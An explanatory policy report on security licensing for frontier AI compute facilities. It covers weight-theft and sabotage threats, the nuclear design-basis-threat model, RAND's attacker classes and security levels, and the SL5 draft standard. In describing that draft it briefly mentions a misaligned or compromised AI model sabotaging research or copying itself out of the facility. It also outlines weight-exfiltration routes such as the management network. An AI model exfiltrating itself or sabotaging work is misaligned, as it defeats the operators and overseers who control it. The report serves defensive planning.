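# Physical, Cyber and Personnel Security Standards for Licensed Frontier AI Compute Facilities

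## The facility, what it holds and what a license could require

A frontier compute facility is a data center or cluster large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models. Training uses very large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. A government could require a license to operate such a site and attach security duties, such as guards at the fence, limits on outgoing network traffic, inspection of chips before installation or vetting of staff. No government is known to do this as of December 2026. Comparable duties appear in American export rules, federal purchasing terms and draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards.

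The clusters at these sites hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an assessment by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, with input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The sites also draw enough power to disturb the electricity grid. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington policy group, warns that attackers who manipulated the scheduling of computing work could make a single facility's demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts.

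### Four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment of such a site into four zones. The paper, released in July 2026 as the initial public draft of NIST Special Publication 800-239, adapts an earlier NIST scheme for scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone contains the servers that train and run models. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors that do AI arithmetic quickly. Fast links connect the accelerators within each rack and the racks to each other, so that thousands of chips work as one machine. While a model trains or answers a request, its weights sit in memory packaged with these chips.

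The storage zone holds raw and processed training data, models, and the intermediate files that training produces. The access zone connects the facility to outside users and systems. Its AI gateway receives users' requests and routes them to servers, and its data transfer nodes move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson consider an AI data center's access zone more exposed than a supercomputer's because it handles a stream of outside requests and exchanges data with outside systems.

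Administrators configure and monitor the site from the management zone. A separate network connects this zone to each server's baseboard management controller, a small processor that runs beneath the operating system. An administrator can use the controller to restart the machine, change how it boots or install new firmware, and an intruder who gains access to it can do the same. Malicious code installed there can survive reinstalling the operating system.

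A regulator would have to account for the facility's layout when writing a rule. A limit on outgoing data that applied only to the access zone would not cover the management network, which IAPS lists as a second route for carrying weights out. The boundary of the site is also uncertain. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links data centers in different places over dedicated fiber so they can train one model together. A license for a single building would leave the cable between buildings unregulated.

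### What an attacker wants

The weights are the most obvious target for theft. They embody investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor, according to IAPS, and a thief can easily use them. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and moving that much data unnoticed is hard.

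Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, so each one is another file to protect. Operators need them because hardware in these dense clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed server can halt a run of several weeks.

Algorithms, meaning the methods a developer uses to train its models, can be simple enough for an engineer to remember and take to another company. Limits on network traffic therefore do little to protect them, and security depends mainly on whom the company hires and what it lets them see. Training data is expensive to collect and may contain personal or regulated information. The chips are scarce and subject to export controls, which makes them worth stealing or diverting. An attacker may also try to interrupt a training run, which can set a rival back by weeks.

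Three kinds of attack follow from these aims, and they call for different defenses.

- Theft takes a copy. An intruder with access to the management network might send a weight file out in small pieces over several months. The operator still has the original and may never notice.
- Sabotage damages or corrupts. Researchers have shown that Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory by reading neighboring cells over and over, work on graphics processors and can badly degrade a model's accuracy. The machine keeps running and produces worse answers.
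- Denial of service stops the work. An attacker can flood a model with requests designed to need unusually heavy computation until ordinary users get no response.

A single attack can fall under more than one of these. On March 1, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones, which the American Security Project describes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of AI work. The attack was both sabotage and denial of service, and encrypting the weights would not have prevented it.

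### Controls, baselines and overlays

Security specialists call each requirement a control. For example, one control might require guards to watch a facility's entrances around the clock. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog, contains more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls, far more than any one system needs.

A baseline is a standard selection of controls from the catalog. An agency chooses one by rating the harm that would follow if outsiders read the information (a loss of confidentiality), someone altered it (integrity) or it became unreachable (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high, and higher ratings bring more controls. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a special use by adding, removing or rewording controls. NIST has published an overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, and Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on it for AI data centers.

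A regulator who starts from an existing baseline has much less to draft, and assessors already know how to check the result. But the baselines were developed for ordinary office and government systems, and some of their assumptions fit an AI cluster poorly. Guo and Tomlinson point out that auditors have traditionally worked from snapshots of a single day, whereas models, data and software in an AI data center change constantly. They propose that the operator log every point where data moves, automatically and in real time, without slowing the computation.

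### How a license condition differs from other rules

A license condition is a duty attached to a government's permission to operate. Running the facility without a license is unlawful, and an operator who breaks a condition can lose its license. Other instruments can contain identically worded security measures but bind different people.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How an operator can avoid it | Example |
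|---|---|---|---|
| License condition | Everyone who runs a covered facility | By not running one | None known for the security of AI facilities |
| Voluntary standard | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts it | By ignoring it | NIST SP 800-239 |
| Procurement rule | Companies that sell to the government | By selling elsewhere | FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use |
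| Export-control condition | Companies that want controlled goods abroad | By doing without the goods | The Data Center Validated End User program |

American law in December 2026 uses the lower three rows of the table. The American Security Project found no federal requirement for background checks or security clearances for people with access to AI data centers. FedRAMP sets physical security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use, but it does not cover a commercial site with no federal customers. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop AI security requirements for its contractors, which is also a procurement measure. A developer that trains a frontier model on its own American cluster and sells only to private customers therefore needs no federal approval of the site's security before it starts work.

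### The Data Center Validated End User program

The nearest precedent for a security license comes from chip export controls. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to a growing list of countries. In October 2024, it opened a faster route (Federal Register, 2024). A data center in an eligible country could apply to become a Data Center Validated End User and, once approved, receive chips without a license for each export. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were not eligible.

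Applicants had to describe the physical and electronic access restrictions at each location, the rules for admitting employees, the network's architecture, and how they would keep out prohibited suppliers. They also had to list current and potential customers and submit an information security plan that covered logging, personnel and incident reporting and stated how much computing each intended use required. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application, and the host country's government had to give the U.S. government assurances about safe and secure use.

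Approval took the form of a letter with conditions fitted to the risk. The operator had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials and report to BIS twice a year. This procedure is very close to facility licensing, but the rule left much of the substance open. Applicants had to show compliance with "relevant NIST standards", and the rule's description of the application did not list which ones, so BIS could require much more of one applicant than of another.

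### The AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions

In January 2025 BIS filled in the substance. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip controls worldwide, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and revised the Validated End User program. An annex, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, listed what an approved operator had to do. Its main security terms were these:

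- The operator had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the program's strictest baseline, plus nine further controls from SP 800-53. In effect that is a baseline with a short overlay. Advanced model weights took the rating "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability alike, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest compliance every year.
- Server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a system that detected intruders at the perimeter, with a response time of 15 minutes.
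- Weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to work out how fast each interface to the weights needed to send information, and cap it there. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.
- Chips had to travel under a shipment security plan with an unbroken chain of custody, and the operator had to report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days.
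- The operator had to screen anyone with unescorted access against US sanctions lists, and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Former employees of companies from those places needed extra vetting.

For a one-terabyte file, the six-month test sets a threshold of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Almost any general-purpose link to the weights would exceed that and trigger the stricter treatment.

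An operator that failed to comply could lose its status in one country or everywhere, and BIS could deny it further chips. That penalty is serious for a company expanding abroad, but a company building only in the United States had no reason to apply because it needed no export authorization for its chips.

The conditions were never tested in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but this did not repeal it. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, concluded that the announcement was not a final action, and Commerce acknowledged that the text would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished a new rulemaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026. The export classification for model weights was also removed, according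 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The 2024 program came from a separate, earlier rule, and the official summary of the November changes does not mention it. The Diffusion Rule remains an example of how such conditions can be drafted, but it provides no evidence about whether operators could have complied or what compliance would have cost them.

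The November rule also requires the owner or operator of an overseas data center to obtain a U.S. license if the center begins supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was outside its export rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The license requirement depends on who the customers are, regardless of how secure the facility is.

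### The January 2025 infrastructure order

President Biden's Executive Order 14141, signed the day before the Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. It required applicants to address security, among other things. Lease terms can be as binding as license conditions, but they don't cover companies that build on private land. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which speeds up permits for large data centers.

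### Proposals for a federal baseline

IAPS wants NIST to work with industry and with defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to write a security standard specifically for AI data centers. The first phase would collect current best practices, and later phases would raise the standard until facilities that met it could withstand the most capable states. IAPS argues that government should step in because some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and other firms, so a company will probably spend too little on prevention. Security features are also cheaper and simpler to design into a building than to add once it is finished, which favors setting requirements before construction, when a license could impose them. IAPS acknowledges that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems, so meeting a strict standard would not guarantee security.

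A 2024 presidential memorandum names 16 critical infrastructure sectors and gives each a lead federal agency. Data centers are not a sector of their own, so no single agency leads the response to an attack on them. To fill this gap, the American Security Project proposes making AI data centers the seventeenth sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would publish minimum standards with NIST. The standards would vary with the sensitivity of the work, the size of the facility and its dependence on shared water and power. To limit the burden to the largest sites, the group would use the size threshold in Executive Order 14318.

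Neither proposal would require a facility to hold a license. IAPS expects its standard to take effect through purchasing and export terms. A new sector would have a lead agency and minimum standards, but no one would need permission to open a site. A licensing law needs an agreed text for its conditions to cite, and either proposal would supply one.

NIST's draft is the most likely starting point for that text, but it covers only part of a facility. Guo and Tomlinson limit it to the computing environment. They call the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel "beyond the scope of this document" and leave them to a related effort. The draft discusses insiders and tampered hardware as threats, but it offers few remedies that extend beyond the machines. It analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations, but it contains no set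 of controls that an inspector could check one by one. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026. NIST scheduled a two-day workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, for the week before it opened the draft for comment, and the topics included construction, physical security and personnel.

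## The attacker a facility must be able to withstand

Before choosing security controls, a regulator has to decide which attackers those controls must stop. American nuclear regulators do this with a design basis threat, an official description of the attacker a licensed site must be able to withstand, but no comparable document binds AI facilities.

### The nuclear rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. A licensee must defend against them "with high assurance", according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

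The current text is section 73.1 of Title 10, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. It contains one threat for sabotage that would release radiation and another for theft of weapons-usable material. Their public wording is almost identical. In both cases the licensee must be ready for:

- a force that can attack as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, or as scattered individuals, using open violence, stealth or deception
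- attackers with military training who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment matters
- inside help, which may be passive (passing on information) or active (opening doors, disabling alarms, joining the fight), and also an insider acting alone
- hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, explosives, incapacitating agents, and land or water vehicles to carry people and equipment
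- a vehicle bomb, by land or water, perhaps timed to coincide with an assault
- a cyber attack, on which the section has no further detail

Power reactors have to guard only against sabotage, because spent fuel is too large, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. A weight file's only such protection is its size, so an AI training site would need to guard against both sabotage and theft.

The public text omits the number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons. These are in secret documents that only cleared people with a need to know may read. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that adopted the present wording, explains how officials chose the number of attackers. They compared the size of the attacking group in hundreds of terrorist attacks, looked separately at the few attacks on protected sites, and studied terrorist training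 manuals. They included only tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for, rather than every conceivable attack.

The commission also limits the threat to the largest force that it believes private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat. It excludes air attack because shooting down aircraft takes military weapons. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the rule favored steel shields or similar barriers around reactors. The commission declined to require them and relied instead on earlier orders that made licensees prepare to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion.

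The commission revises its description of the threat after periodic reviews with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It can change the secret documents without a new rulemaking as long as the changes stay within the text of the public rule. Some commenters called this secret lawmaking. The commission answered that the documents are guidance without legal force and that the public rule contains every binding duty. All comparable sites must prepare for the same threat, but each licensee writes its own security plan, which the commission approves and tests with mock attacks.

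### The case for using one in AI

The argument for copying this arrangement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can judge whether a protection is adequate without knowing which attacker it must stop.
2. Operators who choose the attacker for themselves will tend to choose one they can afford to stop.
3. The government knows more than operators do about what the most capable attackers can do.
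4. Therefore the government should write the description, and the license should bind the operator to it.

A security standard has to define the attacker before it sets limits, as the AI Diffusion Rule's six-month test for links to the weights shows. A link passes if copying the weights over it would take at least six months. That would probably stop a criminal group that had only a few months, but an intelligence agency with a year could copy all the weights without exceeding the limit.

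The evidence that operators plan for whichever attacker suits them is weaker. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that developers and data center operators either treat their sites like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for assurance. This inconsistency could come from ignorance as easily as from a wish to save money. The nuclear record is more suggestive. Industry commenters told the commission that the threat could not exceed what private facilities can reasonably be asked to stop, and that anything larger belonged to national defense. They may have been right, but they also had money at stake. AI operators have a similar incentive to plan for a weaker attacker, because a more capable one costs more to stop.

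The main evidence that the government knows more about attackers than companies do comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the nonprofit research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that relies on published incidents will therefore underestimate attackers. But the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers, so the government's own picture may be far from clear. An operator also knows its own network better than any agency does, which is a reason to keep the approach used in nuclear security, where facilities share a common definition of the threat but have site-specific plans.

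The operator also needs this knowledge. The NRC shared drafts of its secret documents with the nuclear industry's trade association, which had the clearance and a need to know. An AI licensee would need cleared staff to read such an annex. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes a looser arrangement, in which the National Security Agency would extend its voluntary threat detection and analysis for industry to AI developers and data centers that hold frontier weights.

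### Five classes of attacker

The closest thing to a design basis threat for AI is a scale RAND published in 2024, which sorts operations by operational capacity from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the scale to the theft of training methods.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
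|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead, with far fewer resources |
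| OC4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access developed over decades |

Each class includes the abilities of those below it, and RAND pairs each with a security level of the same number. The budget rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, so a license that named only "a foreign state" would leave open whether the facility must withstand OC4 or OC5, the choice that most affects cost. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful. The budgets also understate a state's capability, because a state can reuse its tools, so one more attack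 costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

The scale has gaps as a license text. RAND built it to study the theft of weights and did not cover sabotage or interruption, although its list of 38 attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeover. The scale also puts lone insiders in the same class as criminal gangs, because defending against either takes about the same investment. The nuclear rule includes the more dangerous case of an insider working with an outside force, and an AI license text should include it too.

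The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes as its main adversary OC5, with its 1,000 people and budgets of up to $1 billion. It also covers sabotage and loss of access, and it protects research code and the data going into and out of models as well as weights. Its main case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models rival states would want to steal or stop. The draft counts a misaligned or compromised model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a form of insider, but has no measures specific to that threat.

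### The enemy-state objection

An operator could reply that nuclear law excuses licensees from defending against this attacker. Section 50.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts applicants for reactor licenses from providing measures specifically against attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage, by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote it amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, repeats the exclusion under the title *Attacks and destructive acts*. Adopting the whole nuclear model for AI facilities, exclusion included, would remove most of the reason for having the rule, because a foreign state is the main attacker people fear there.

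In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the design basis threat describes attackers' capabilities, regardless of who they are or who sent them. Guards must be able to stop a force of the specified size and equipment even if a foreign government might be behind it. Attacks that require an army or an air force are outside the design basis threat.

Private companies may be unable to withstand an OC5 attacker even without an armed assault. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the top two levels might be unachievable without government help. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A regulator that applied the nuclear test of what a private force can reasonably be expected to defeat might well set the AI threat below OC5.

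One option is to divide the work with the government. Under a provision of the Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear site that relies on outside armed responders must delay attackers long enough for police or others to arrive and stop them. It must also give the responders information about the facility, make training available to them and describe their role in its plan. An AI campus could work the same way, with strong doors that hold intruders until police arrive and caps on outgoing data that slow a thief until someone notices. The Air Force would deal with aircraft, and the intelligence agencies would supply warnings.

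The weakness is the vague boundary between licensees' duties and the government's. The NRC declined to draw a fixed line, calling one neither possible nor desirable, and it expects guards to keep resisting a larger force with declining effectiveness. An armed attack is obvious to everyone, but a slow intrusion into a management network can go unnoticed, and without a clear line the company and the agency may each assume that the other is watching for it.

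Another reply is to limit the threat to covert operations. A state that wants to copy weights usually wants to avoid notice, so it has to get past the operator's own locks, employees and networks, which the military does not guard. RAND made much the same assumption, as most of its analysis of states concerns a foreign government copying weights in secret. The wording of section 50.13 also leaves room for this limit. It covers "attacks and destructive acts", and copying a file destroys nothing, although an operator's lawyers would surely argue that an intrusion is an attack.

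Secrecy alone is a poor test for sabotage. A hidden firmware flaw that ruins a training run is covert and a missile is overt, but a few saboteurs without uniforms who cut the cooling pipes at night are hard to classify. It is better to use both limits, applying the covert test to theft and digital sabotage and the private-guard test to physical assault.

### What real attackers have done

Few thefts are publicly documented. FBI officials warn that China and other states are targeting American AI companies, and OpenAI has reported breaches aimed at details of its model designs, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the think tank CSIS. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. Drawing on press reports about Mistral and Meta, RAND counts at least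 one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

None of these is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. RAND explains this by saying that the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years, which is plausible but hard to check. The case for planning against OC5 rests more on what states have done to other targets than on anything known to have happened at an AI company. For example, RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011.

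Physical attacks are much better documented. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that in Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS), drones hit two sites directly and a nearby explosion damaged a third, in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's model Claude. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes a further strike, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies in the region.

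In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers recovered using backups or copies elsewhere. In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and then hit one that the bank Sberbank was building. The Yandex sites housed supercomputers with American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reported that the attacks appeared to target Russia's AI development.

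Fences, cameras and gates did nothing to stop these strikes. Kahn notes that they stop people on the ground, and that an attacker can put a site offline by destroying some of its chillers without touching a server. All of the strikes took place during wars, within drone or missile range of one of the combatants. They are strong evidence that states will attack data centers in wartime, but much weaker evidence that a campus in the American interior would be attacked in peacetime. They do still support a duty to limit the damage an attack there could cause.

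### How quickly a written threat goes out of date

AI is changing what each class of attacker can do. Someone used o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which the FAR.AI talk treats as a milestone. IFP, a think tank, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI concluded in June that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

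RAND's definitions can account for some of this because they describe operations "comparable to" a given number of people. If ten criminals with good AI tools can do the work of a hundred specialists, they move up toward OC4 without changing the definition of that class. But many more groups would then qualify as OC4, and a regulator who had judged OC4 attacks rare would have to reassess how likely they are.

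The nuclear process is slow by comparison. The NRC issued new threat orders 19 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the rule that made them generally applicable took effect in April 2007. An AI regulator could keep the public text broad, review the secret annex twice a year and call an extra review when a new model is much better at hacking. Frequent changes would be hard on licensees, who can't rebuild a guardhouse every six months, and the NRC agreed that changes to its own secret documents need a documented evaluation.

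### A draft for a training campus

Take an invented campus in the United States where one developer trains frontier models and stores their checkpoints. It serves no outside customers, because the developer sells access to its finished models from other sites. A short public text might read:

1. The licensee shall defend with high assurance against covert operations to copy weights, checkpoints or training code, or to corrupt a training run. The attacker has the equivalent of 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and the resources of a state.
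2. The attacker may enter through networks, tamper with equipment before delivery and recruit staff. One privileged employee may take an active part, and others may pass on information.
3. The attacker may use any AI model on general release at the date of the latest threat review.
4. An armed group may enter at several points with hand-held weapons and explosives, and may use a vehicle bomb. A secret annex sets the group's size and the bomb's.
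5. The licensee need not stop aircraft, missiles or drones, but no strike on a single building may destroy the only copy of a model or disable the whole campus.

The first clause sets the attacker at OC4. The third lets the assumed threat rise as AI advances, with no change to the text. The fifth follows from AWS's loss of data in the Gulf, and it conflicts somewhat with the first because each backup is another copy that an attacker could steal.

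| Attack | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder sends out a checkpoint in small pieces over eight months | Yes | Covert, and within a year |
| A bribed technician installs altered firmware that spoils a training run | Yes | Covert sabotage with one active insider |
| An OC5 operation spends three years and $500 million | No | Beyond the stated people, time and money |
| Two privileged employees conspire to copy weights | No | The draft assumes only one active insider |
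| Military drones destroy the cooling plant | Only the damage | The armed forces have to stop them |
| Foreign troops seize the campus | No | Beyond any private guard force |
| A rival trains a cheaper model on answers bought from the developer's public service | No | The queries never reach the campus |

The last row describes distillation. NIST's draft guidance says AI data centers "must strive to detect and mitigate such attacks", according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. If the same campus also processed customers' requests, the regulator would have to add a clause on distillation.

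An attack that the text leaves out may still be likely. The government may worry most about the OC5 operation, and leaving it out is defensible only if an agency has agreed to help against it. The AI annex assumes a single insider, which is a weaker assumption than the nuclear one. In 2007 the NRC removed the word "individual" from its provision on inside help so that it could assume more than one person. If the AI annex assumed two insiders, requiring two employees to approve every transfer of weights would no longer be enough by itself.

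## Graded security levels and what should trigger them

After describing the attacker, a regulator has to decide how much protection is enough. The usual shorthand in AI is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, which match its five attacker classes. A license could require "SL3" instead of listing pages of measures. The regulator would also have to specify which facilities need SL3 and from what date, which is harder than defining the level.

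### How RAND built the scale

RAND started by listing ways to steal model weights. It included an attack method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The list has 38 methods in nine categories, from attacks on unpatched software to bribery.

Experts then scored each method for each attacker class, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the team's summary of opinion rather than calculated averages.

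These scores largely determined the security level of each protective measure. RAND put a measure in the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 for the attack method the measure counters. For example, if a method scores 1 for amateurs, lone professionals and criminal gangs but 3 for a state's standard operations, defenses against it first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are similarly beyond the three lower classes but feasible for states. RAND then revised the lists in rounds of consultation, because some measures depend on others and a system needs backup layers of defense in case one fails.

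### What each level adds

RAND calls the list of measures for a level its benchmark, and each benchmark includes all the measures below it.

| Level | Whom it must stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
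| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Weights on dedicated devices behind software that resists copying, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Isolated weight storage, output rates capped in hardware, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

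SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied without gaps. It does not address insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4 the operator relies on hardware instead of software at critical points. FedRAMP High, the core of the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions, is a single item in the SL4 benchmark.

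The definition of SL5, the highest level, offers weaker assurance than those of the first four. A system at one of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces.

Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A thief who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server does not need to get past the defenses around the main copy. A license should therefore require an operator to meet every requirement of a security level, rather than earn a passing total of points.

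### What is feasible

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected it to require help from national security agencies. Confidential computing, an SL4 measure that processes data in a hardware-protected area the machine's operator cannot read, was not yet ready for production use. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

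RAND has since become more optimistic about sites for running finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators can build very secure ones today using proven technologies. Such a site has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would not work for a training cluster, because researchers there change their code constantly.

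### The SL5 Standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues posted in May 2026, is the most detailed text for any of the levels. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

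The draft is an overlay of 43 controls from ten NIST SP 800-53 families. Communications protection (11), supply chain (9) and acquisition (5) account for more than half of the controls. Three cover buildings and three cover personnel. For each control, the draft reprints NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks NIST leaves to the user, and adds guidance. For instance, NIST's control on entry vestibules lets the organization choose where to put them, but the overlay requires one at every entrance and exit of the hardened zones.

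Thiergart and colleagues included only measures that operators must plan years ahead. A chip designer must build security features into a processor before the design goes to the factory, and a finished hall is hard to shield against stray signals. They aim to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a prepared operator could activate it within six months. Later versions will add the remaining controls on top of IL6, the Defense Department's highest grade for cloud services.

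A regulator would need to do a lot more drafting before adopting this version as a license condition. Ten of the 43 controls mainly tell the operator to apply NIST's existing supply chain guidance. The draft caps outgoing data without giving a number, and it leaves open whether weights need their own rack, room or building. The operator decides which models the strictest rules cover, and its own security chief or site manager certifies the building. The draft lists two open questions: how much that self-certification is worth, and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

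Practical experience with the security levels is only beginning. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock data centers in coordination with frontier developers. A standard for SL3, the middle of the scale, may follow, since the agenda that NIST (2026) published for its July workshop includes a RAND talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard". The hypothetical campus in the previous section, which faces an OC4 attacker, would need SL4, the level between SL3 and SL5.

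### Where developers stand

Most leading developers have safety policies that cover the security of model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 policies that do so and nine that use capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. The two 2026 policies below show how far a company will go voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model:

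- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm
- models that could fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up

Anthropic promises less for its own models and declines to commit unilaterally to the measures in the industry-wide column. At the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 package. At the research threshold, it promises ambitious security research projects, and it reported in April 2026 that it had launched them.

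Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI. The company now argues that a developer who paused alone would fall behind while the least careful developers set the pace. Whether or not this justifies dropping the promise, it is a good argument for licensing, because a duty on every developer removes the disadvantage of acting alone. Anthropic writes that third-party governance of all frontier developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations.

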